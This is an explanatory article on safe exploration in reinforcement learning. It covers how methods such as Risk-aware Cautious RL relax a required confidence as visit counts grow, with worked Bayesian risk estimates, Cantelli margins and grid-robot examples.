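# Safety thresholds that relax with visit counts in reinforcement learning

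## Why a learning agent starts cautious, and what a visit count tells it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error without being shown the right answer. It receives a number that scores the result of each attempt, and over many attempts it shifts towards whatever scores well. This is a problem when some of the actions it might try are irreversible. Safe exploration is the study of how an agent can avoid serious harm both during and after learning. One family of methods requires strong evidence of safety at first and weaker evidence as the agent gains experience. These methods measure experience with a visit count, which is the number of times the agent has been in a situation or has taken a given action there.

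### A robot on slippery ground

In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) tested a method of this family, Risk-aware Cautious RL (RCRL), on a 20-by-20 grid. A simulated robot starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach a goal region on the far side of a narrow bridge. Some squares are deadly, and the ground is slippery, so the robot does not always move in the direction it chooses.

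A state is the situation the agent is in, here the square the robot occupies on the grid, so there are 400 states. An action is a choice open to the agent, which can move right, up, left or down, or stay put. Transition probabilities, written P(s′|s,a), give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The robot goes the way it chose with probability 96% and slips in some other random direction with probability 4%. The reward is a score of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the robot reaches the goal, enters a deadly square or uses up 400 steps. The next episode begins back in the corner.

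A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. If the condition holds, every visit to a square is a fresh draw from the same distribution, so the agent can pool all its visits. It could not pool them if the ice wore thinner with each crossing. When there are finitely many states and actions, the transition probabilities fit in a lookup table, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls a tabular representation. The robot's table has 2,000 rows, one for each state-action pair.

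A deadly square on this grid scores 0, exactly like a harmless one. The same is true in Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake*, a practice environment with 16 squares in its smaller version, where falling into a hole ends the episode but carries no penalty. On its default ice, a move goes the intended way only one time in three. Such rewards give an agent only a weak reason to stay alive, so RCRL adds a separate safety requirement. It also assumes that the robot can see which squares within two steps of it are deadly. At the start, however, the robot doesn't know how likely each action is to carry it somewhere it did not choose.

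### Why ordinary exploration is unsafe

An agent usually remedies that kind of ignorance by trying things. Q-learning, the standard method against which Mitta and colleagues compared RCRL, keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward that follows each action in each state. Its convergence proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every reachable state indefinitely, which on the grid includes stepping towards the deadly squares. Many exploration methods also add a bonus for whatever the agent has seldom tried. One of them, R-MAX, assigns the largest possible reward to every transition the agent has not yet learned well. A cautious agent instead treats a low visit count as a reason to hold back.

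In the grid experiment, Q-learning with a penalty but no safety filter entered deadly squares an average of 990.5 times over 1,500 episodes, against 414.6 successful crossings. In a simulation these failures use up some computer time, because the next episode puts the robot back in its corner, but outside a simulation they would destroy about 990 robots.

Many of the proofs also assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) points out that optimism about untried actions presupposes that later gains can offset early errors. Some errors, however, leave the agent unable to continue. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a good average reward still leads to a bad outcome. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but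 cuts through a crowd, where a bystander wrecks the robot for good on an average of one trip in a hundred. The safe route avoids the crowd and takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip, against 80 for the safe route. Yet a robot that always takes the direct route has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips, and from the 23rd trip onwards even its expected total is lower than the safe route's.

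Without some such assumption, learning from scratch comes with no safety guarantee. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows why with a problem called Heaven or Hell. One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell which is which before it picks, so it can neither ignore an untried action nor safely try it. Methods with guarantees rely on outside help, such as periodic resets, prior knowledge or a supervisor to ask. A supervisor alone is not enough. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general an algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, unless the supervisor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. In RCRL, visit counts add to three kinds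 of outside help but cannot replace them. The agent restarts after each failure, sees nearby danger, and begins with a prior belief about what its actions do.

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) gave an early exact formulation of the problem. They call an environment ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other, or informally, if "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". An environment where a helicopter can crash is not ergodic, so they use a weaker condition. The agent starts from a home state and is recalled at a random time T. Its policy is δ-safe if some return policy would then bring it home with probability at least δ, averaged over all the dynamics the agent considers possible. The return policy must be the same for all of these dynamics, because the agent doesn't know which are the real ones. The agent can explore as much as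 it likes, provided its policy is δ-safe.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so the method imposes a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. On a simulated patch of Mars, 2 km by 1 km, a rover without the constraint promptly got stuck in a crater. With δ at 0.98, the rover reduced the entropy of its terrain model, a measure of how much it still had to learn, by 7,680, compared with 3,214 for the unconstrained rover, so the constraint also improved exploration. A constraint that used only the average of the possible transition probabilities, ignoring how uncertain they were, did as badly as no constraint.

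In an earlier workshop paper of the same title, Moldovan and Abbeel listed another option, keeping the agent inside a set of safe states. RCRL is closer to that option, since it measures risk as the probability of entering an unsafe state within a stated number of steps after an action. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines the two ideas. Its algorithm works outward from states known to be safe while preserving a way back.

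### Randomness and ignorance

The Mars result depends on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty that the word "risk" tends to obscure. On the slippery grid, a robot that stands beside a deadly square and steps directly away from it still has a 1% chance of sliding into it. A million more visits would not change that chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) calls this kind of randomness aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is the agent's ignorance of whether the chance is 1% or 10%, which more data can reduce.

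Suppose the robot has moved up from one square five times and never slipped. Its observed slip rate there is zero, but if the true rate were one in five, it would still complete five moves without slipping about a third of the time, so the square could still be quite dangerous. Suppose it has also moved up from another square 500 times and slipped 20 times. The observed rate there is higher, at 4%, but the robot can estimate the true rate much more accurately. An agent that compared only the observed rates would prefer the first square, even though it knows less about it.

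Random slips also keep the risk from falling below a certain level, however much the robot learns. In one setting, Mitta and colleagues allowed a risk of only 0.33%. With an accurate model of the slips, no action next to a deadly square can meet that limit.

The line between the two kinds depends on the model. Variation that counts as noise in one model may be learnable in a richer one, as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes. If most slips happened on wet patches and the robot's state included wetness, part of the 4% would stop being random. The distinction mostly holds in practice because an agent works with one model at a time, but "irreducible" is always relative to what the agent records.

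*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that some ignorance survives any quantity of the data an agent is currently collecting and disappears only with data from a different source. It therefore rejects the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that enough data will remove. Similarly, a robot that always moves left from a certain square can return there ten thousand times without learning what happens when it moves up.

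### What a visit count measures

It matters which visits the agent counts. The count n(s) is the number of times it has been in state s, and n(s,a) is the number of times it has taken action a there. Summing n(s,a) over all actions gives n(s). A robot with n(s) = 100 that went left 97 times and up 3 times has decent evidence about left, very little about up, and none about right, down or staying put.

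RCRL uses both counts. The confidence it requires falls as n(s), the number of visits to the current state, grows, but it estimates an action's effects from the n(s,a) outcomes observed after taking that action there. A robot can therefore visit a square often enough to relax the requirement without ever having tried an action that the relaxed requirement now permits. How much harm this does depends on how quickly the requirement falls and how uncertain the agent remains about the untried action.

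Either count measures how much evidence the robot has, but not what that evidence shows. Fifty moves without a slip give the same n(s,a) as fifty moves with ten slips. A count at one square also doesn't cover the squares around it. The risk of an action is measured over several steps, so it also depends on the ground at the next square, which the robot may never have visited.

### Three quantities that can change with experience

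A cautious agent can test an action by adding a margin for uncertainty to the action's estimated risk and checking that the total stays within a limit. This test depends on three separate quantities. The risk limit, Φmax, is the largest risk the agent may accept. The required confidence is how sure the agent must be that the true risk is within that limit. The width of the uncertainty is how far the true risk might plausibly be from the estimate, and it can be expressed as a standard deviation. The margin is a multiple of this standard deviation, and the multiple increases with the required confidence.

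An action with an estimated risk of 3% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points fails a 5% risk limit if the agent adds a margin of two standard deviations, because the total is 7%. The action would pass if the designer raised the limit to 7% or reduced the margin to one standard deviation, which under RCRL's formula means lowering the required confidence from 80% to 50%. It would also pass if further trials left the estimate at 3% and halved the standard deviation.

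A blocked action can become allowed in three ways. Raising the risk limit means accepting more danger. Lowering the required confidence keeps the limit but means accepting weaker evidence that the action respects it. Gathering more data changes neither standard, but gives the agent more information. An observer who saw only the robot's behaviour could not tell which of these had happened.

Published methods differ in which of these they change. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) block any action whose chance of a violation is too far above that of the safest action available. The designer can change this risk limit while the agent is running. Moldovan and Abbeel keep δ fixed, but an action their explorer first rejects can become acceptable once it has seen more of the map.

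RCRL holds Φmax fixed and lowers the required confidence through a function C(n), which starts below 1 and tends to 0 as visits to the state accumulate. The uncertainty also narrows as the agent observes more transitions. An RCRL agent therefore becomes less cautious both because the designer chose a decreasing C(n) and because the agent has more data.

The phrase "shrinking safety threshold" is misleading because it refers loosely to all three quantities, and shrinking them can have opposite effects. A smaller risk limit makes an agent stricter, whereas a lower required confidence or a smaller width makes it more permissive.

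Data narrow the agent's uncertainty anyway, but Mitta and colleagues also lower the required confidence because the agent may need to take actions it is less sure of to find an optimal policy. Under a fixed, strict threshold, it might never try those actions and so never collect the data that would reduce its uncertainty about them.

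## Estimating the risk of an action from transition counts

The safety test needs an estimate of each action's risk and the standard deviation of that estimate. RCRL computes both from a record of where each action has led. It first uses this record to form beliefs about single moves, then chains those beliefs to estimate risk over several steps.

### From counts to transition probabilities

For each state-action pair, the agent keeps one number per possible next state. These numbers are written α₁, α₂ and so on, and their total is α₀. Their initial values express the agent's prior, its belief before it has any data. Each time the agent takes the action in that state, it adds one to the number for the next state it reaches.

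Suppose the robot on the slippery grid tries to move up from some square. It may go up, slip right, left or down, or stay where it is. It starts with no information, so it sets the entry for each of these five outcomes to 1. In ten tries, it goes up nine times and slips left once. The entries are now 10 for up, 2 for left and 1 for each of the others, for a total of 15. The robot therefore estimates a 67% chance (10/15) of going up, a 13% chance of slipping left and a 7% chance of each outcome it has never seen.

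The entries are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to one. Its density at the list p₁, p₂, … is proportional to the product of the terms p_j^(α_j − 1). By Bayes' rule, observing a move to state k multiplies this product by p_k, which raises the exponent of p_k by one. The posterior is therefore another Dirichlet distribution, and the agent updates its belief by adding one to α_k. A prior is called conjugate when the posterior belongs to the same family, as it does here. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the same rule for data that arrive in batches, where the vector of counts is added to the vector of parameters.

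The posterior mean and covariance follow directly from the entries:

p̄_j = α_j / α₀

Cov(p_j, p_k) = p̄_j (δ_jk − p̄_k) / (α₀ + 1)

Here δ_jk is 1 when j and k are the same state and 0 otherwise, so the variance of a single probability is p̄_j(1 − p̄_j)/(α₀ + 1). For the slip to the left, the standard deviation is 8.5 percentage points. The covariance between the probabilities of two different outcomes is always negative because the probabilities must sum to one, so a higher chance of going up leaves less for the other outcomes.

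RCRL added the variance to an earlier method by some of the same researchers. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) kept similar counts but used them only for the mean. Under its update rule, an agent that had taken an action once estimated the probability of the outcome it saw at 100%. The estimate would have been the same after a thousand identical outcomes, so it did not reflect the amount of evidence.

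RCRL keeps a separate Dirichlet distribution for each of the grid's 2,000 state-action pairs and treats them as independent. *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses the same model but takes a chosen quantile of the posterior at each step of the look-ahead, where RCRL takes the mean. With independent distributions, the designer doesn't have to assume that neighbouring squares behave alike. But this wastes data on this grid, because the ice is equally slippery everywhere and the robot still has to learn how slippery it is separately for each square and direction.

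The model also works only when there are few enough possible next states to list. In continuous environments the agent can't count every transition, so *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) replaces the counts with an ensemble of neural networks.

### Looking several steps ahead

RCRL measures risk over m steps, since a robot can step safely onto a square from which it will probably slide to its destruction. Write r_m(s,a) for the estimated risk of taking action a in state s, and r_m(s) for the estimated risk of being in s with m steps to go. The calculation starts from the end:

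r₀(s) = 1 if the agent can see that s is unsafe, and 0 otherwise

r_{n+1}(s,a) = Σ p̄(s′|s,a) · r_n(s′), summed over the next states s′

r_{n+1}(s) = the smallest r_{n+1}(s,a) over all actions a

The risk of an unsafe state stays at 1, so a robot that enters a deadly square counts as lost even if it could have left. The agent repeats the last two lines until it reaches m steps.

The third line assumes that after the action, the agent will do whatever it currently believes is safest. Some assumption about later actions is necessary because the risk of an action depends on what the agent does next, which in turn depends on its risk estimates. Fixing the later actions removes this circular dependence. Mitta and colleagues defend their choice with the example of someone learning to fly a remote-control helicopter. The learner lifts off for a moment, lands at once, and after enough repetitions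 tries going slightly higher. Because the learner returns to safety after each small risk, the relevant danger is that of taking the risky action and then behaving as cautiously as possible.

An RCRL agent behaves this way when no action passes its safety test. If some actions pass, it chooses among them by expected reward, so its next action may be more dangerous than the calculation assumed. The true risk of its behaviour can then exceed r_m(s,a) even if every transition probability is exact. The agent may also be wrong about which later action is safest. The "true risk" that RCRL tries to estimate is the risk of taking the actions the agent currently believes are safest, and safer ones may be available.

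Hasanbeig and colleagues made the opposite assumption, that later actions would be the worst possible. On their version of the grid, a move succeeded 85% of the time, so the estimated risk of standing next to a deadly square was at least 85%, because the worst next action is to walk into it. With the safest next action, the risk would be a few per cent. Careless behaviour later on can't raise the risk above the pessimistic estimate, but this estimate treats every square near a hazard as nearly fatal, and their robot had to cross a narrow bridge between hazards.

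### What the agent can see, and how far it looks

In the first line of the calculation, "can see" means that the agent's sensors show which of the states reachable within O steps are unsafe, where O is the observation boundary. RCRL requires m to be no larger than O. Otherwise the sum would treat an unsafe state beyond the boundary as safe, with a risk of 0. The boundary also keeps the calculation small by limiting it to nearby states. If the sensors are unreliable, the designer can replace each state's 1 or 0 with the probability that the state is unsafe.

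On the bridge grid, m and O were both 2, so the robot ignored anything more than two steps away. This is harmless if the robot can always turn back in time. If the ice sloped so steeply that a robot three steps from the edge could no longer stop, the two-step risk estimate would still be zero when the robot could no longer avoid going over.

Mitta and colleagues compared two horizons in a version of Pacman, a maze game where the player must collect two pieces of food while a ghost chases it. An agent that looked two steps ahead took 311 episodes to bring its success rate above 75%, and the ghost caught it 77 times. An agent that looked three steps ahead took 275 episodes and was caught 68 times. Both failed in about 25% of episodes because the runs stopped once the success rate passed 75%, so the gain was in speed of learning. The evidence is weak, since each setting was tested with only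 one agent. A longer horizon can only raise the estimated risks, so, as Mitta and colleagues point out, a lower risk limit might have had the same effect.

Conversely, a shorter horizon relaxes the safety test even when the limit stays the same, because the agent no longer counts dangers further ahead. Hasanbeig and colleagues had their agent look fewer steps ahead as visits to a state accumulated, down to a single step.

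Whatever the value of m, the limit applies to the risk of each decision, not to the total risk of the journey. The shortest route across the bridge takes 22 steps, so a robot with a 1% chance of being destroyed at each step would fail to arrive about one time in five.

### A two-step example

The agent still needs a standard deviation for its m-step risk estimate. With the later actions fixed, the probability of each path that ends in an unsafe state is the product of the transition probabilities along it, and the risk is the sum of these products. The risk is therefore a polynomial in the transition probabilities, so uncertainty about each probability contributes to uncertainty about the risk.

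A robot is considering a move that could land it on a deadly square, an exposed square next to a deadly one, or a clear square with no danger within one further step. From the exposed square, its safest action leads to either a deadly square or a clear one. The robot's transition counts all started at 1, and it has since made the first move 17 times and taken the safest action from the exposed square 8 times.

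| Move | Outcome | Prior entry | Times seen | Posterior entry | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Deadly | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5% |
| First | Exposed | 1 | 3 | 4 | 20% |
| First | Clear | 1 | 14 | 15 | 75% |
| Second | Deadly | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| Second | Clear | 1 | 8 | 9 | 90% |

Let u be the chance that the first move is immediately deadly, v the chance that it leads to the exposed square, and q the chance that the second move is deadly. The two-step risk is u + vq. With the estimated probabilities, this is 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.10, or 7%.

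For the variance, RCRL replaces the polynomial with its first-order Taylor expansion, a linear approximation that is accurate near the estimated probabilities. The slopes show how strongly the risk responds to each unknown. It changes by 1 per unit of u, by q̄ = 0.1 per unit of v, and by v̄ = 0.2 per unit of q. In general, the approximate variance is the sum, over all pairs of outcomes of the same action in the same state, of the two slopes multiplied by the covariance. Different state-action pairs contribute no cross terms because the model treats them as independent. Here the sum is

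Var(u) + 0.1² · Var(v) + 2 · 0.1 · Cov(u,v) + 0.2² · Var(q)

= 0.002262 + 0.000076 − 0.000095 + 0.000327 = 0.002570

The standard deviation is the square root of this variance, about 5.1 percentage points. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from u, the chance of an outcome the robot has not seen in 17 attempts.

More practice at the first move would shrink the first three terms but not the last. If the robot made that move a million times without learning anything more about the exposed square, and v stayed at 20%, a standard deviation of 1.8 points would remain. Yue, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *Consistent Variance Estimation for Q-Function Estimators in Finite-Horizon MDP Tree Search* for planners that evaluate moves by simulation. A variance estimate that treats the values of later states as known is too low, and extra samples of the first move never correct it. RCRL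 avoids this mistake because its sum includes the later moves.

In the example, a first-order expansion omits the term Var(v) · Var(q) from the exact variance. That term is 0.00006, or about 2% of the total. Yue and colleagues call the corresponding term in their formula negligible because it is the product of two quantities that both approach zero as data accumulate.

The approximation is worse when harm requires two rare events and the agent has seen neither. Suppose the risk is vq, and the robot has tried each move the same large number of times without either event occurring. The dropped term is then a third of the exact variance, so RCRL's standard deviation is about 18% too small. More trials without either event don't close the gap, because all the terms shrink at the same rate. A cautious agent can naturally end up in this situation, where it is somewhat more confident than its own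 beliefs justify.

The estimated risk can also be slightly off. If the robot might make the same move twice in a row, the calculation multiplies two probabilities from the same Dirichlet distribution, and the average of their product no longer equals the product of their averages. Mitta and colleagues prove that their approximations become accurate as the number of visits goes to infinity.

### One action that has never caused harm

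In a simple example of a safety rule, an agent has one action with an unknown chance of immediate harm, and the risk limit Φmax is 1%. The agent's prior is uniform, so it considers every chance of harm from 0 to 100% equally plausible. It has tried the action n times without harm.

With only two outcomes, the Dirichlet distribution becomes a Beta distribution. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), with one entry for harm and one for no harm, and n safe trials turn it into Beta(1, n+1). The formulas above then give

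mean = 1/(n+2)

standard deviation = 1/(n+2) × √((n+1)/(n+3))

The square root soon approaches 1, so the standard deviation is almost the same as the mean.

| Safe trials n | Estimated risk | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 28.9 |
| 5 | 14.3% | 12.4 |
| 20 | 4.5% | 4.3 |
| 98 | 1.00% | 0.99 |
| 500 | 0.20% | 0.20 |

The observed rate of harm is zero in every row with any trials, yet the estimate falls to the 1% limit only after 98 trials. The posterior has a long right tail, and even then it gives a 37% chance that the true risk is above 1%. Because the standard deviation nearly equals the mean, adding a margin of k standard deviations multiplies the estimate by roughly 1 + k.

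After a single accident, the agent needs many more safe trials to lower its estimate of the risk. If one of the 98 trials had been harmful, the estimated risk would be 2%, and the agent would need another 100 safe trials to bring it down to 1%.

### Priors as imaginary visits

The prior entries are added to the real counts, so a prior has the same effect as visits that never took place. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), amounts to one imaginary harmful trial and one imaginary safe one. Beta(1, 99) adds 98 more imaginary safe trials. An agent that starts with it has the same belief before acting as a uniform-prior agent would have after 98 real trials without an accident.

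If the designer is right, the agent avoids a long and possibly dangerous period of learning. But if the action causes harm one time in ten, the imaginary trials keep the estimated risk too low. After ten trials with one accident, an agent that started at Beta(1, 99) would estimate the risk at 1.8%, compared with 17% for an agent with the uniform prior. The evidence would carry as much weight as the prior only after about 100 real trials.

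A prior can also delay an agent without changing its initial risk estimate. Beta(10, 10) puts the risk at 50%, as the uniform prior does, but it includes ten imaginary accidents, so the agent needs 980 safe trials to lower its estimate to 1%.

Mitta and colleagues gave their robot three priors on the bridge grid. Each prior had an entry of 1 for every slip direction and an entry of 1, 12 or 96 for the intended direction. The priors are therefore equivalent to 5, 16 and 100 imaginary visits to every state-action pair, and they put the chance of slipping in any one direction at 20%, 6.25% and 1%. The true chance is 1%. When the robot has a single deadly square beside it, the third prior gives it a Beta(1, 99) belief about the chance of sliding into that square. The agent in the one-action example reaches the same belief after 98 safe trials.

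Even the first prior, which Mitta and colleagues call completely uninformative, contains some information about safety. It treats five outcomes as equally likely, one of them deadly, so the chance of harm is 20%, whereas a uniform prior over harm and no harm would make it 50%. How dangerous an untried action appears therefore depends on how finely the designer divides the outcomes.

Dividing them too finely creates another difficulty. Most actions can lead to only a few states, and *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) warns that with a large state space, an agent with a Dirichlet prior may need many examples to learn that most states are very unlikely to come next. If the robot had an entry of 1 for each of the 400 squares and then moved up successfully 100 times, it would put the chance of going up at only 101/500, or about 20%, and give the other 80% to squares where the move had never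 taken it. The paper recommends priors that assume only a small subset of states can follow. The percentages in the bridge experiment imply that Mitta and colleagues dealt with this by giving each action entries only for the five places it could lead.

Imaginary visits change the estimated risk and its standard deviation, but C(n) depends only on real visits. When a robot with the third prior reaches a new square, it therefore estimates the risk as if it already had experience there, while C(n) is still as strict as it is for a robot with none.

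## Choosing how fast the required confidence falls

Once the agent has an estimated risk and a standard deviation for an action, RCRL sets the margin to k standard deviations, where k depends on the required confidence C.

### From a required confidence to a margin

Mitta and colleagues derive the margin from Cantelli's inequality, which limits how likely a random quantity is to exceed its mean by a given amount. The inequality uses only the mean and the standard deviation, so it holds for a distribution of any shape. If the agent's belief about a risk has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then for any positive λ

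Pr(risk ≤ μ + λ) ≥ λ² / (σ² + λ²)

To prove the inequality, let t ≥ 0. Whenever the risk exceeds μ + λ, the square (risk − μ + t)² exceeds (λ + t)². That square has a mean of σ² + t², so it exceeds (λ + t)² with probability at most (σ² + t²)/(λ + t)². The bound is tightest at t = σ²/λ, where it equals σ²/(σ² + λ²). Subtracting this from 1 gives the inequality.

To reach a confidence of C, the agent sets the right-hand side equal to C and solves for λ, which gives λ = σ√(C/(1−C)). The test is therefore

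μ + kσ ≤ Φmax, where k = √(C/(1−C))

| Required confidence C | Multiplier k (Cantelli) | Multiplier if the belief were a normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4.36 | 1.64 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 1.28 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | −1.28 |

Cantelli's multipliers are larger because they have to cover the worst possible distribution. For C = 0.8, the worst case is an 80% chance that the risk is half a standard deviation below its mean and a 20% chance that it is two standard deviations above. Real posteriors seldom look like this, so an agent that passes the test at C = 0.8 is usually more than 80% sure. Bounds that use more information about the data, such as the Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson bounds, can be narrower.

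The last row matters for a method that lowers C towards zero. Under a normal curve, a required confidence below 50% produces a negative margin, so the agent would accept actions whose estimated risk is over the limit. Cantelli's multiplier never falls below zero, so the value the agent compares with Φmax is never lower than the estimated risk, however small C becomes.

The inequality is exact, but RCRL applies it to an approximate mean and standard deviation. If RCRL underestimates the standard deviation, the margin is too small by the same proportion.

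### Caution relaxes twice

Mitta and colleagues require C(n) to start below 1 and fall towards 0. It has to start below 1 because k is infinite at C = 1, and no action could pass unless the agent had no uncertainty about it at all. One function that meets the conditions is C(n) = 0.95/(1 + n/100), which starts at 95% and has halved after 100 visits. Its multiplier is

k(n) = √(0.95 / (0.05 + n/100))

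Suppose the estimated risk of an action stays at 4% as the agent repeats it. After n tries, the standard deviation of the estimate is roughly √(0.04 × 0.96/n), which falls as 1/√n. If the required confidence C stays at 0.95, the margin also falls as 1/√n. If C falls as 1/n, then k falls as 1/√n too, so the margin falls as 1/n.

| Times taken | Standard deviation | Margin with C fixed at 0.95 | Margin with C = 0.95/(1 + n/100) |
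|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.96 points | 8.5 points | 1.9 points |
| 400 | 0.98 points | 4.3 points | 0.47 points |
| 1,600 | 0.49 points | 2.1 points | 0.12 points |

Quadrupling the data halves the margin if C is fixed and cuts it to a quarter if C falls. With a risk limit of 5%, the action passes after 7,296 trials if C is fixed and after 189 if C falls. At 189 trials, under the agent's belief, the chance that the true risk is above 5% is still a little under one in four.

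If the action has never caused harm, the estimated risk and its standard deviation both fall faster, as about 1/n. The margin then falls as 1/n if C is fixed, and as n to the power −1.5 if C falls as 1/n.

Song and colleagues prove a version of the first relaxation for rewards. Their agent is more pessimistic when it uses a lower quantile. For a fixed policy and quantile, the average distortion this introduces shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the total number of observed transitions, so pessimism about what the agent doesn't know fades without any change to the quantile.

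Mitta and colleagues' reason for relaxing a second time, that the best policy may depend on actions the agent is still unsure of, applies to fewer actions than it first appears to. If the agent keeps taking an action whose true risk is below the limit, it gathers data, and the action will eventually pass at any fixed C below 1. An action whose estimated risk is above the limit will fail however low C becomes. Lowering C to zero is necessary only for an action whose estimated risk is below the limit but whose standard deviation never shrinks because the agent never takes it. For every other action that eventually passes, a falling C only makes it pass sooner.

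It is also unclear from this argument why the agent should take these risks late, since a discovery is most useful early, when the agent has the most time left to use it. The best explanation is probably that an agent that knows its surroundings can retreat more reliably after a bad move. RCRL's risk calculation assumes such a retreat, but the visit count at one square is only a rough measure of how well the agent could make it.

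### What is left when C approaches zero

At C = 0, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only at least 0% confidence, which any action satisfies. Mitta and colleagues say that the agent still never takes an action whose estimated risk is above Φmax. However, it may have to take such an action when no action passes.

Testing only the mean is still useful because, over a single step, the posterior mean is exactly the probability of harm on the next attempt, given the agent's prior and data. If the prior is right, an agent that only accepts actions with an estimated risk of 1% or less will suffer harm on at most 1% of those attempts, averaged over many situations.

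Uncertainty does not make this average worse. An agent that starts with a uniform prior and then has 98 safe trials estimates the risk at 1% and has a 50% chance of at least one accident in the next 100 trials. If it knew the risk was exactly 1%, the chance would be 63%. The expected number of accidents is one in both cases, provided that an accident doesn't end the trials. The uncertain agent is more likely to have no accidents, but also more likely to have several.

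The margin matters to a designer who wants each action to stay within the limit, rather than only the average over all the actions an agent might have accepted on the same evidence. It also gives some protection against a bad prior. An agent that starts with 98 imaginary safe trials estimates the risk at 1% before it has done anything. With a 1% limit, a test that uses only the mean lets it act at once, even if the action really causes harm one time in ten. At C = 0.95, the mean plus the margin is 5.3%, so the action fails the test.

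The averages-only constraint failed on simulated Mars terrain, which suggests that relaxing toward a mean-only test could be unsafe. But that rover used averages from the start, when it had the least data. RCRL approaches a mean-only test after many visits, when the estimate is usually better, at least for the actions it has been taking.

### The shape of the curve

The conditions on C(n) allow very different curves. Their effects can be compared on the action that has never caused harm, with a uniform prior and a 1% limit. After n safe trials, the action passes if

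[1 + k(n) × √((n+1)/(n+3))] / (n+2) ≤ 0.01

and the posterior chance that the true risk exceeds 1% is 0.99 to the power n+1. The agent has no other action, so it goes on using this one whether or not it passes, and n(s) and n(s,a) are equal.

| Rule | Safe trials before the action passes | C at that point | Chance that the risk exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean only | 98 | 0 | 37% |
| Step: 0.95 up to 99 visits, then 0 | 100 | 0 | 36% |
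| Exponential: 0.95 × e^(−n/100) | 150 | 0.21 | 22% |
| Hyperbolic: 0.95/(1 + n/100) | 172 | 0.35 | 18% |
| Hyperbolic, but never below 0.8 | 298 | 0.8 | 5% |
| Fixed at 0.95 | 534 | 0.95 | 0.5% |

In every row, the agent is more confident than the rule requires. The hyperbolic rule requires 35% confidence, but the agent has 82%, because this posterior is far from the worst case that Cantelli's inequality allows for. The falling rules are therefore safer in this example than C alone suggests. Still, compared with the fixed rule, the hyperbolic rule cuts the waiting time by two thirds but makes the accepted action about 38 times as likely to break the limit.

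The speed of the curve has a small effect here. Replacing the 100 in the hyperbolic rule with 10 lets the action pass after 126 trials, and replacing it with 1,000 lets it pass after 270. The effect is small because the estimated risk has to fall to 1% before the action can pass under any rule, and that alone takes 98 trials. With an optimistic prior there is no such delay, so the speed of the curve matters much more.

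Plotting k is more useful to a designer than plotting C, because the multiplier is very sensitive to C when C is close to 1. Under the hyperbolic rule, k falls from 4.36 to 3.08 in the first five visits while C falls only from 0.95 to 0.90, so much of the caution is lost almost immediately. The hyperbolic and exponential curves separate later. After 1,000 visits, k is still 0.31 under the hyperbolic rule, but it is below 0.01 under the exponential rule, where the agent is in effect testing only the mean.

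None of these curves depends on what happened during the visits. If one trial causes harm, the estimated risk rises, and the hyperbolic rule accepts the action after 280 trials instead of 172. The extra trials lower C to 0.25, so the accepted action has a 23% chance of breaking the limit, compared with 18% for an action with a clean record. With C fixed at 0.95, the same accident delays acceptance from 534 trials to 814, and the chance of breaking the limit falls slightly, to 0.3%. A designer who wants C to fall with visits could avoid this problem by resetting n to zero after each accident.

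A floor on C keeps the guarantee from becoming empty, but it violates RCRL's condition that C must tend to 0. It may also block an untried action forever if the action's standard deviation is too large for the floor.

### Thresholds on the count itself

Several older methods skip the confidence calculation and change the agent's behavior in a single step once the visit count is high enough. R-MAX, as Technion's *Efficient Exploration* describes it, treats a state-action pair as unknown until the agent has tried it m₀ times, then replaces the optimistic assumption about the pair with the observed averages. E³ applies the same idea to whole states, treating a state as known once the agent has sampled every action there often enough. Both methods draw the agent toward states or actions with low counts.

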